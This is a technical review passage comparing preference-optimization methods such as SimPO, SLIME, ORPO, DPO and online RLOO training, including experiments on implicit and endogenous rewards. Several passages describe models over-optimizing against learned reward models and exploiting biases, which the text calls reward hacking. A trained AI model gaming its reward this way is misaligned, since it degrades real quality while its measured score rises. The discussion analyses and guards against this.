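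Another remedy is to change the shape of the reward so that reducing P by the same factor for both answers changes the difference between their rewards. Çağatan and Akgün list AlphaPO (2025) among the SimPO variants that reshape the reward. One family of shapes replaces log P with (1 − P^(−α))/α, which approaches log P as α approaches zero.

With α = −0.5, the gap between the scores of A and B is 0.97 in Model 1 and 0.43 in Model 2, so the loss is higher for Model 2, which has drifted. With α = 0.5, the gap grows from 6.1 to 13.7, so lowering both probabilities reduces the loss. A positive α is not necessarily harmful in practice, because the pair also loses its weight sooner when the gap grows faster.

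### SLIME

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine a supervised term with a direct limit on how far the rejected answer can fall. Their loss has three parts:

L_SLIME = −λ_w · ℓ_w + λ_l · mean over t of [ softplus(−log π_θ(t) − δ) ]^p + λ_d · max(0, m_h − Δ) · σ( −κ(Δ − m_s) ).

Here ℓ_w and ℓ_l are the average log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected answers, Δ is ℓ_w − ℓ_l, t runs over the tokens of the rejected answer, and softplus(u) = log(1 + e^u). The paper's method section uses summed log-likelihoods, but the gradient analysis in its appendix uses averages, which make more sense given how small the paper's margins are.

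The first part is the usual supervised term, with a weight of 0.1. The second penalizes very low probabilities for the rejected answer's tokens, because rejected answers also contain correct grammar and sound reasoning that the model should retain. With δ = 1.25, p = 2.5 and the weight of 0.1 included, a token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.01 and one with probability 0.01 contributes 2.1.

The third part widens the gap between the answers but becomes zero once the gap reaches the hard margin m_h = 1.5. The sigmoid factor, with the soft margin m_s = 1, weakens the push before that point. If the two answers are equally likely and all the rejected answer's tokens have the same probability, the upward push from the second part balances the downward push from the third when that probability is about 0.016. In the three-answer example, SLIME's loss is 0.57 for Model 1 and 2.35 for Model 2.

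Afanasyev and Iov tested the method on three small models. They fine-tuned each on a third of UltraFeedback and used the rest for preference training. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, and the Arena-Hard figures are win rates against Gemma3-4B-it.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, MT-Bench | Llama 3.2 3B, Arena-Hard | Qwen3 4B, MT-Bench | Qwen3 4B, Arena-Hard | Gemma 3 4B, MT-Bench | Gemma 3 4B, Arena-Hard |
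|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 4.56 | 7.5 | 5.40 | 32.1 | 4.71 | 7.6 |
| DPO | 4.92 | 11.1 | 5.30 | 39.0 | 5.15 | 11.8 |
| SimPO | 4.22 | 7.6 | 5.72 | 25.8 | 5.03 | 0.7 |
| SLIME | 5.49 | 9.7 | 5.93 | 39.8 | 6.15 | 13.1 |

SLIME had the highest MT-Bench score on all three models. The paper says that SLIME consistently outperforms DPO and SimPO on both benchmarks, but DPO scored higher than SLIME on Arena-Hard with Llama, and the margins of error on Arena-Hard overlap for all three models.

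SimPO's results look like a collapse, especially the 0.7 for Gemma, and Afanasyev and Iov attribute them to the model "unlearning" good answers. They report no likelihoods, KL divergences or mathematics scores that would confirm this. They also tried only one setting per method, with the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, for all of them. The margin for SimPO was 0.2, below the range that Meng and colleagues recommend, and the paper doesn't state SimPO's β. Poor tuning could therefore explain much of SimPO's deficit.

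In the Gemma ablation, removing SLIME's supervised term lowered its MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, the largest drop from removing any part, which supports the case for an anchor. But on Arena-Hard, SLIME without that term still scored 11.1, far above SimPO's 0.7, so the missing supervised term can't be the main reason for SimPO's collapse there. SLIME's limit on the rejected tokens, its hard margin or SimPO's untuned settings could each explain the gap, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

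## Training online with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty

SimPO and ORPO normally train on a fixed set of pairs. In online training, as in RLHF with PPO, the model writes new answers at every step and a separate reward model scores them. Any answer that becomes common therefore gets a score. In the three-answer example from the previous section, Model 2 gives answer C 89% of the time, although C never appears in the data. Online training would soon sample C, and a low score would make it rarer. But if the reward model scores C too high, the model learns to give it even more often and moves further into text that the reward model can't score accurately.

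The core of SimPO is the offline solution to the maximum-entropy objective. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether a model can maximize the same objective online, using RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), an algorithm that needs no value model. RLOO samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. If four answers have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the update makes the last more likely because its reward is 4 above the average of the other three. It makes the first less likely because its reward is 2.67 below the average of its other three.

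They compared two ways of adjusting the reward model's score r_φ:

KL penalty: r_φ(x,y) − β [ log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]

Entropy bonus: r_φ(x,y) − (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x)

The entropy bonus is larger for answers to which the model assigns lower probability. Without the division by length, the model could increase the bonus just by writing longer answers. At an average log-probability of −1 per token, a 50-token answer would get a bonus of 50β and a 10-token answer 10β, whereas with the division both get β.

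### Results by model size and learning rate

Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset in at most 53 tokens. Each run made about one pass through the data, and they tried six entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the models' summaries against the dataset's own.

| Model | KL penalty, 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁷ | Entropy bonus, 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
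|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Works well | Over-optimizes | Stable, beats the starting model | – |
| Pythia 2.8B | Works well | Over-optimizes | Over-optimizes, no better than the starting model | Over-optimizes, no better than the starting model |
| Pythia 6.9B | Stable | Over-optimizes | Stable | – |

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the entropy bonus failed at every model size and every coefficient. For the 2.8B model, this finding rests on a brief remark that higher learning rates failed quickly, since the paper's list of settings includes only the two lower rates. Çağatan and Akgün describe training the 6.9B model at 10⁻⁷ as stable but don't claim a higher win rate.

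At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the 1B model did about as well without the entropy bonus as with it. The run without the bonus had no KL penalty either, so the low learning rate alone was enough to keep the model from over-optimizing in one pass. The entropy bonus shrank during training in the stable runs and grew in the over-optimized ones.

The entropy bonus was also weaker than the KL penalty. Its coefficient multiplies an average over tokens, while the KL coefficient of 0.05 multiplies a sum. For a 50-token summary, even the largest entropy coefficient is equivalent to a coefficient of 0.01 on the summed log-likelihood, a fifth of the KL coefficient. The failures may therefore come more from the missing KL penalty than from the bonus itself. A stronger bonus probably wouldn't have helped, given where it pulls the model.

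### The restoring force

Çağatan and Akgün explain the failures by comparing how the two terms respond when the model drifts. The KL penalty grows as the model moves away from the reference model and pulls it back, whereas the entropy bonus increases as the model's probabilities shrink, so it doesn't counter the drift. A worked example with 50-token answers shows the difference, using β = 0.05 for the penalty and β = 0.5 for the bonus.

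| Answer | Average log-probability, trained model | Average log-probability, reference | KL term | Entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent summary | −1 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Strange text, model confident | −1 | −5 | −10 | +0.5 |
| Strange text, model less confident | −3 | −5 | −5 | +1.5 |

The KL penalty lowers the total reward for strange text even if the reward model scores it highly. The entropy bonus is the same for a fluent summary and for strange text if the policy gives both the same high probability, and it is larger for strange text that the policy gives a low probability.

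The entropy bonus pulls the model towards the uniform distribution. This would stop the model from collapsing onto a single answer, but it also pulls a model that starts out fluent towards gibberish.

Measurements of drift fit this account. With the KL penalty, divergence from the reference model rose at first and then grew only slowly. With the entropy bonus, it grew roughly linearly in the 1B and 6.9B models, without an immediate collapse. The 2.8B model over-optimized severely at similar divergences, so no single amount of drift is safe for every model. Çağatan and Akgün also measured how far the model moved between consecutive updates. These steps stayed bounded in the KL runs but kept growing in the entropy runs, even though the entropy runs used much lower learning rates. Bounded steps did not always prevent over-optimization, which still occurred in some runs with a weakened KL penalty.

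### Tighter clipping and a reversed sign

The optimizer was one possible cause. Like PPO, the training code clips each update, which removes the incentive to change a sampled answer's probability by more than a set fraction, normally 20%. Çağatan and Akgün cut this fraction to 0.01% for the 2.8B model, but the steps still grew and the model over-optimized. Clipping limits each step relative to the model just before it, so many small steps in the same direction can add up.

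They also reversed the sign of the entropy term, which rewards the model for being confident:

r_φ(x,y) + (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x).

The reversed version trained stably on the 1B model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with β at 0.05 or 0.1, so adjustments of this kind don't always make training unstable. At 0.05, its win rate was competitive with the KL penalty's. Learning stalled at values of 0.2 and above, while 0.01 left the model too unconstrained. The result at 0.01 suggests that the 1B model over-optimizes at this learning rate whenever it isn't restrained enough, with or without an entropy bonus.

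No coefficient worked for the 2.8B model. Çağatan and Akgün report that coefficients below 0.05 constrained it so much that the reward stopped rising, while coefficients of 0.1 or more led to over-optimization. The 1B model showed the opposite pattern, and the 2.8B result is hard to explain because a weaker term should constrain a model less. Their sweep also included only one value below 0.05. A reward for confidence can't replace a reference model anyway, because it would score the fluent summary and the confidently written strange text in the example above equally.

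Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge other limits to the experiments. Each configuration ran once, so chance could explain why the 2.8B model did worse than both the smaller and the larger one. All runs used one task and one family of fairly small models, with a language model as the judge instead of humans. They tried to add Anthropic's dialogue dataset but couldn't get DPO to beat the starting model on it. They call their evidence for the mechanism correlational.

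### SimPO's success offline

Online training with an entropy bonus is fragile, so SimPO's success without a reference model needs an explanation. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed dataset and the target margin γ play the role in offline training that a reference model plays online. They add that a low learning rate can't be the whole reason, because one SimPO configuration for Llama 3 uses a higher rate than DPO does.

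In the paper's own SimPO runs on Pythia 1B, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, larger margins only made over-optimization worse, which doesn't support its claim about the margin. This makes sense, since a margin pushes the rewards of the two answers further apart and does nothing to limit how far the model moves from its starting point.

The fixed dataset is a better explanation, but it didn't prevent over-optimization at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ either. In the 1B model, offline training with SimPO and online training behaved much alike. Both failed at 10⁻⁶, but SimPO did well at 2 × 10⁻⁷ and online training at 10⁻⁷. The contrast between them depends mostly on the 2.8B model, which Çağatan and Akgün didn't train with SimPO.

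The form of the loss probably matters too. SimPO's loss has no entropy bonus, so it doesn't reward the model for spreading probability over unlikely text. Each pair's weight in the gradient also shrinks as the model learns that pair, whereas RLOO keeps updating the model as long as some sampled answers score higher than others.

### SimPO and ORPO on fresh samples

One compromise between online and offline training is to sample answers from the current model, build preference pairs from them, train offline on those pairs, and repeat. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with SimPO to teach an 8-billion-parameter model to cite its sources. It scored each citation by how much more probable the model's statement was given only the cited sentences than given everything else. The best of ten sampled citations became the preferred answer, and the original became the rejected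 one.

With a fixed dataset, more training eventually made the results worse. The table shows citation quality on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, as an F1 score that combines precision and recall.

| Training examples | F1 | Citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| 1,000 | 65.7 | 90.1 |
| 2,000 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| 4,000 | 70.3 | 134.1 |
| 8,000 | 64.4 | 195.2 |

Chuang and colleagues attribute the decline to drift away from the collected data, made worse by the lack of a reference model. When they trained in three rounds of 2,000 new examples, sampling again before each round, quality improved every time. Fresh samples seem to have helped, but the three rounds used only 6,000 examples, and they did not run DPO on the 8,000 to test whether a reference model would have prevented the decline. Citation length also grew steadily, which suggests that the model was exploiting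 a bias in the pairs as well, even though they had padded the shorter citations to balance the lengths.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used ORPO in the same way in *SAPO*, on models of up to 2 billion parameters. The model sampled solutions to mathematics or programming problems, and a verifier scored each step. Before each round of ORPO, they retrained the verifier. As part of this, they checked where it predicted a solution first went wrong by sampling continuations from that point and seeing whether any reached the known answer. Accuracy on GSM8K rose in every round.

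| Model | Supervised only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 34.2 | 37.0 | 38.1 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.1 | 29.4 | 32.6 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.1 | 46.1 | 48.1 | 49.7 |

Scores on MBPP, the programming test from the same source as the training problems, also rose every round, but results on problems from other sources were mixed. This method has several protections that online training with an entropy bonus lacks. ORPO's supervised term keeps the model close to good solutions, and known answers keep the verifier reliable. In Chen and colleagues' published algorithm, each round also retrains the original model on the accumulated data, so drift can't build up from one round to the next.

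A reference model can't stop drift from building up over a run if it moves along with the trained model. *When and What to Teach* (2026), on training web agents while they work, allows either SimPO or DPO for each update and resets DPO's reference to the latest model each time. DPO therefore limits drift within an update but not over the whole run, so it differs less from SimPO than it does in a single offline run.

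Fresh samples may account for a fairly small part of online training's advantage. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO, an online method that scores a group of answers to each prompt and favors those above the group's average, with fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers. GRPO scored 10.9 percentage points higher. Three rounds of fine-tuning, with new samples each round, closed only 3.2 points of that gap, and even evaluating the same model on a different machine changed scores by up to 2.3 points.

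### Accurate rewards and the KL penalty

Even with a KL penalty, online training depends on an accurate reward. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a large reward model as the true judge, so that they could measure exactly what training was supposed to improve. They trained Llama 3 models offline on the judge's preferences, online on the judge's scores, and online on the scores of a second reward model trained on the judge's preferences. The table shows how often the judge scored the trained model's answers higher than the starting model's. RPO-bwd is their online method, and both online methods penalize divergence from a reference model.

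| Training | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, fixed pairs | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| RLOO, true judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| RPO-bwd, true judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| RLOO, learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.6% |
| RPO-bwd, learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |

When the online methods were trained with the learned reward model, its scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. SimPO trained on the judge's preferences did much better than the online methods trained with a reward model fitted to those preferences. One RLOO run with a KL penalty also broke down midway, even though it used the true judge, so the penalty doesn't guarantee stability either.

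When the judge was accurate, moving far from the starting model did no harm. Sun, Zhang and colleagues repeated RPO-bwd for three rounds on the 70B model, each time using the latest model as the reference. The win rate on AlpacaEval prompts reached 93.8%, compared with 85.5% for a single round.

Some online methods drop the KL penalty altogether when training on mathematics problems with known answers, which allow an even simpler reward. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a variant of GRPO that gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. The paper argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from the initial model, so a penalty for doing so is unnecessary. The method uses a fixed rule instead of a learned reward model to avoid reward hacking.

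A rule that checks the final answer stays accurate however strange the preceding text becomes, which removes the first of the two usual reasons for a KL penalty. The second reason, preserving variety, still applies. In the team's early runs with ordinary PPO and GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the sampled answers to some prompts became nearly identical, the opposite of what happened in the over-optimized Pythia runs.

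DAPO kept entropy higher by raising only the upper clipping limit, from the usual 20% to 28%. With a 20% limit, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one update, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted. The higher limit gives unlikely tokens more room to rise. DAPO drops the KL penalty, but clipping still limits each update.

Higher entropy wasn't always a good sign in these experiments. GRPO averages its loss over the tokens of each answer, so a token in a long answer counts for less, as it does in SimPO. The team found that this penalized gibberish and repetition in long answers too weakly, and that entropy and length grew too much. Weighting all tokens equally made the growth in length healthier.

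DAPO's changes raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 50. In the step-by-step results, this gain comes from the changes to clipping, sampling, token weights and the treatment of overlong answers. None of these results compares training with and without the KL penalty, so DAPO shows that training can succeed without the penalty but not that removing it helped.

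## The implicit reward as a measure of answer quality

Online training needs a score for answers that no judge has seen. A model trained with DPO, SimPO or ORPO can provide one without further training, since its implicit reward can be computed for any new answer and used to rank samples, filter data or label more pairs. Whether this reward measures quality depends on what it represents after training, which differs between DPO and the reference-free methods.

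### Change and level

DPO's reward, leaving out the prompt-only term that cancels within a pair, measures how much an answer's likelihood has changed from the reference model's. It is zero for every answer when training begins, then becomes positive for answers that grow more likely and negative for those that grow less likely. A reference-free reward starts from the likelihood the model already gave the answer, so its final value reflects both what the model learned from the preferences and how predictable the text was beforehand.

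Suppose two answers to the same prompt have 100 tokens each, and training makes A slightly less likely and B more likely.

| Answer | Average log-probability before | Average log-probability after | DPO's reward, β = 0.1 | SimPO's reward, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| B | −2.0 | −1.6 | +4.0 | −3.2 |

Judged by change, B leads by 5, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that it wins 99% of comparisons. Judged by level, A leads by 1.4, and B wins only 20%. SimPO's reward is the sum of a part from the starting model and a part from training:

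(β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x) = (β/|y|) log π_ref(y|x) + (β/|y|) log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ).

The starting model contributes −1.6 for A and −4.0 for B, so A leads by 2.4. Training contributes −0.2 for A and +0.8 for B, which reduces A's lead by 1.0 without reversing it.

If A and B were a training pair in which the judge preferred B, SimPO would keep raising B's reward relative to A's, because the model still ranks A higher. Training makes no such correction for answers outside the training data. Suppose a correct 20-token answer contains a rare surname with a log-probability of −9, and its other tokens average −0.5. A wrong answer is identical except that it has a common surname with a log-probability of −1. At β = 2, SimPO's reward is 0.8 lower for the correct answer than for the wrong one. The name has no effect on DPO's reward if the policy and reference model give it the same probability.

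DPO's reward also has a clear zero point, which marks an answer exactly as likely as before training, not an answer of average quality. Averaged over the trained model's own answers, the reward equals β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), which is never negative, however bad those answers are. A model's own implicit reward therefore isn't evidence that its answers have improved.

SimPO's reward is never positive, and it reaches zero only if the model assigns probability 1 to every token of the answer. ORPO's log odds are zero when the geometric mean of the token probabilities is one half. Neither zero point depends on the starting model or on which answers judges preferred.

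Anyone who kept the starting model can subtract its log-likelihoods from SimPO's reward after training, but SimPO didn't fit this difference to the preferences. If the preferred answer's reward was already much higher than the rejected answer's before training, the loss is small from the start and the preferred answer's reward may hardly change, so the difference understates how strongly the judge preferred it.

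### Agreement between reward and likelihood

SimPO gives up the zero point, but its reward always ranks answers in the same order as their average log-likelihood. DPO's reward often ranks them differently. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, the preferred answer had the lower average log-likelihood. They also cite a concurrent study, which found that the average log-likelihoods of existing DPO models ranked pairs no better than chance, even after extensive training.

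Liu and colleagues found a similar result for summed log-likelihoods. Length alone is unlikely to explain both findings, because long answers tend to have lower sums, but in Meng and colleagues' DPO model they tended to have higher averages.

The KL-regularized objective allows this mismatch, so it isn't necessarily a fault. In the first three-answer example, the ideal model at β = 1 still gave the second-best answer more often than the best one. A model that has solved DPO's problem exactly can therefore have a correct reward and still assign a higher likelihood to a worse answer.

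Çağatan and Akgün describe SimPO's advantage as agreement with the likelihood ranking at generation time, but SimPO's reward matches only the ranking by average log-likelihood per token. As the padding example showed, a longer answer can have a higher average than a shorter one and still be less likely as a whole.

A better argument for SimPO's reward is its accuracy. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, it consistently agreed with the preference labels more often than DPO's reward did, which Meng and colleagues take as a sign that it generalizes better. But the held-out pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so a reward could score well by picking up wording that happens to go with good answers in that dataset. The experiments with larger target margins also showed that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better generated answers.

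### Checking an answer and producing one

Testing on unfamiliar answers is a harder check, and there implicit rewards have often done worse than separate reward models. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the reason by comparing two very similar designs. An explicit reward model runs a language model over the prompt and answer, takes the final hidden representation h(x,y), and computes a score

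r(x,y) = ⟨u, h(x,y)⟩,

where u is a vector of learned weights. An implicit reward model uses DPO's log-ratio instead. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

Razin and colleagues prove that DPO's implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one even if the model remains unlikely to produce a correct answer. One explanation in earlier work was that an implicit reward model must also learn to produce correct answers, which is often harder than recognizing them. If training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β) and then rescales all probabilities to sum to one, every correct answer has a reward δ higher than every incorrect one, so any positive δ gives a perfect ranking. With δ = β, the probability of a correct answer grows by a factor of at most about 2.7, so correct answers that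 together had a probability of one in a million would still have less than three in a million.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. They trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 graphs of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On new graphs, the implicit reward scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward. Yet the model behind the implicit reward didn't generate a single valid route, even for the training graphs.

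The proof depends on subtracting the reference model. Suppose the starting model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.3 and a correct one 0.000001. DPO's reward ranks them correctly as soon as the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's rises slightly. A reward based on the summed log-likelihood alone ranks them correctly only after that ratio has grown by a factor of 300,000. If this reward ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, the model's most likely answer must be correct. The model might still fail to generate that answer, since sampling doesn't reliably find the most likely one. But checking and producing answers are more closely tied without a reference model, so the explanation that Razin and colleagues reject for DPO could still hold in part for reference-free rewards.

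### Dependence on particular words

Razin and colleagues locate the main cause in how a training step on one pair changes the reward of other answers. For this analysis they hold the hidden representations fixed. The explicit score of a new answer then changes in proportion to

⟨h_new, h_w − h_l⟩,

where h_w and h_l are the representations of the preferred and rejected answers. The score rises if the new answer's representation is closer to the preferred answer's. Since representations tend to capture meaning, a paraphrase of the preferred answer should benefit even if it has no words in common with it.

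The change in a new answer's implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from that answer and one from a training answer. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two contexts times a coefficient. The coefficient is positive if the tokens are identical and can be negative if they differ. It is most likely to be negative when each token would be plausible in the other's place, as is usually the case for synonyms, which compete for probability at the same position.

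In a four-word example, training on a preference for "Yes" over "No" raises the unnormalized score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Sure | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.45 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.45 |
| Never | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.45 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes" but loses probability, and its log-ratio is identical to that of "Never", so DPO gives "Sure" and "Never" the same reward. The paper's second theorem generalizes this. With fixed representations and one-token answers, an implicit reward model ranks pairs of unseen tokens with exactly 50% accuracy throughout training, however well it fits the training data. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the representations are well organized.

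The same argument gives a different result without a reference model. "Sure" is three times as likely as "Never" both before and after training, so a likelihood reward still ranks "Sure" higher. Its accuracy on tokens unseen in training is therefore the same as the starting model's. This is better than chance if the starting model tends to assign good answers higher probability, and worse if it doesn't.

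Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small models, updating all the parameters. The training data consisted of statements, each with a preferred answer that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and a rejected answer that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward model ranked these answers perfectly, even for new statements. When the answers were reworded, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%.

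A score of 2% is far below the 50% that the theorem predicts, and the wording of the paraphrases may explain part of the gap. The reworded agreeing answers all begin "My response would be", and half of the rejected training answers begin with "My". Training therefore made "My" a less likely first word, which lowers the implicit reward of the agreeing answers. The reworded disagreeing answers begin with "I", which none of the training answers do. The result is still evidence that implicit rewards depend on particular words, but a different set of paraphrases might have given a much less extreme score.

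### Accuracy on chat, mathematics and code

The larger experiment used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained each as both an explicit and an implicit reward model, once on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback and once on 1,000 math pairs from RewardMATH. They tested every reward model on both datasets, on reworded and translated versions of the UltraFeedback answers, and on the math and code parts of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

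| Test pairs | Chat training, explicit | Chat training, implicit | Math training, explicit | Math training, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
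| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After chat training, the explicit models did better on every version of UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes of wording, but the chat results don't show this as clearly as the averages suggest. With paraphrasing, the explicit models lost 6.5 points and the implicit ones 6.7. With translation, the explicit models lost 9 to 11 points and the implicit ones only about 3. The implicit models were behind on the reworded versions mainly because they were already 10.6 points behind on the original answers. Razin and colleagues reply that ordinary test answers also differ in wording from the training answers, which is reasonable but makes their explanation harder to test.

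The mathematics results fit the account better. After training on RewardMATH, both explicit and implicit models ranked its test pairs almost perfectly, but only the explicit models kept this accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The implicit models fell to chance on those pairs, 22 points below implicit models trained only on chat data. What they learned from RewardMATH evidently didn't carry over to other mathematics. However, the two datasets come from different sources and may differ in more than their wording.

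On code, the implicit models were more accurate after both kinds of training, by 8 and 14 points. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work, but the result shows that explicit reward models aren't always more accurate.

The training conditions were also unusual for preference optimization. The models went through the data five times and ended up ranking more than 99% of the training pairs correctly, so they had ample opportunity to memorize words. A typical DPO or SimPO run makes one pass through about 60,000 pairs. The implicit reward of Liu and colleagues' DPO model ranked 72% of UltraFeedback's validation pairs correctly, which is closer to the accuracy of the explicit models here than to that of the implicit ones. The comparison is rough because the models and test pairs differ, but more data may well narrow the gap between implicit and explicit models.

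### Scoring without the reference model

Razin and colleagues also tested whether the reference model was the cause. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the chat pairs with log π(y|x) as the reward, which is the bare loss with β = 1. Like DPO's reward, this reward was less accurate than explicit reward models on reworded answers and at least as accurate on mathematics and code.

This is the most direct evidence here on reference-free rewards, and it suggests that dropping the reference model neither creates nor removes the reward's dependence on wording. It covers only one model and one training set, and it doesn't include SimPO's length normalization or margin, or ORPO's odds or supervised term. Averaging the log-likelihood wouldn't remove the competition between synonyms, which arises at each position before any averaging. But it could change the accuracy, because it changes which pairs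 count most in training.

A third design in the same paper also gets its reward from token probabilities but avoids much of the problem. It shows the model the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. After chat training, it ranked 71.4% of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly. On the reworded and translated pairs it averaged 66.6%, about the same as the explicit models' 66.5%. The dependence on wording therefore comes from scoring an answer by its own probability, whereas this design scores the same word, "Yes", however the answer is phrased.

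### Rewards from ordinary language models

If training on preferences adds so little on unseen wording, the starting likelihood matters more. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that this likelihood is a good reward by itself. They say that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function, which they call the endogenous reward and obtain from inverse reinforcement learning without preference pairs.

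One method of inverse reinforcement learning looks for a Q-function that makes the observed choices as likely as possible. For a token a after the text s, it maximizes

Q(s,a) − α log Σ_a′ exp(Q(s,a′)/α).

This is α times the log-probability of a under a softmax of the scores Q/α, so maximizing it is the same as ordinary next-token training. The language model's raw scores are therefore already a solution. Writing V(s) for the second term without its minus sign, the reward for a token is

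r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′),

where s′ is the text after adding the token. Over a whole answer, the V terms cancel except the first, which leaves

r(x,y) = α log π(y|x) + V(x).

Apart from a shift that depends only on the prompt, this is the maximum-entropy reward behind the bare loss, applied here to a model that has not been trained on preferences. *From r to Q* had already shown that every language model is optimal for some reward, good or bad. To connect the reward with quality, Li and colleagues therefore need to assume that whoever wrote the training text was an expert who chose answers with probability proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the true reward. Under this assumption, answers that appear more often are better.

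That assumption is plausible for carefully chosen answers but much less so for general web text, where a common misconception can appear more often than its correction. If a wrong answer is ten times as frequent as the right one, a model that predicts the text perfectly will reproduce that ratio and give the wrong answer an endogenous reward 2.3α higher.

Li and colleagues also prove that, under the expert assumption, the preference probabilities predicted by the endogenous reward differ from the true ones by at most αHε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the model's largest error in any token's log-probability. With α = 1 and 200 tokens, this bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if ε is below 0.01. A real model is unlikely to be within 1% of the expert's probability for every token in every context.

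The argument has to rely more on the experiments. The paper uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no further training, to score pairs from RM-Bench, another test of reward models. It describes the results as initial.

| Reward model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B (explicit) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
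| Nemotron 340B (explicit) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| Tulu 2 13B (trained with DPO) | 66.4 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 85.4 | 63.8 |

The endogenous reward matches trained reward models without any preference training of its own, which is a surprisingly good result. But its overall lead of 0.1 points is too small to mean anything and comes entirely from chat. It is behind both explicit models in mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. The four scores in the first row also average 71.5, not 70.2, a discrepancy that the three trained models' rows don't have. The model behind the endogenous reward is instruction-tuned, so its likelihoods may already reflect earlier preference training.

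On Multifaceted-Bench, which tests the preferences of different kinds of users, the endogenous reward ranked 59.3% of pairs correctly. The best training-free alternative, in which the model compares the two answers directly, reached 56.9%. On the part drawn from UltraFeedback, the endogenous reward ranked 55.0% correctly. Liu and colleagues' two starting models, scored by the same kind of summed likelihood, ranked fewer than 44% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Whether starting likelihood is useful or misleading evidently depends on the model and the kind of pair.

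Instructions in the prompt can make the implicit reward more useful. Li and colleagues used a dataset with separate preferences for four fields and gave the model a system prompt for each. With the academic prompt, the model ranked 76.9% of the academic pairs correctly. With the entertainment prompt, it ranked 72.1% of the entertainment pairs correctly but only 30.4% of the academic pairs. Prompts can therefore steer the reward, which confirms that a likelihood measures how well an answer fits the text before it. SimPO and ORPO training could in principle benefit from this too, but only if the prompts describe what a good answer is like.

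Li and colleagues also used the endogenous reward for reinforcement learning, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with a frozen copy of itself as the reward model. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. They attribute such gains to correcting errors that build up over a long answer. In their theory, the model's gap to the expert is bounded by a multiple of H² after imitation and of H after reinforcement learning, where H is the answer length.

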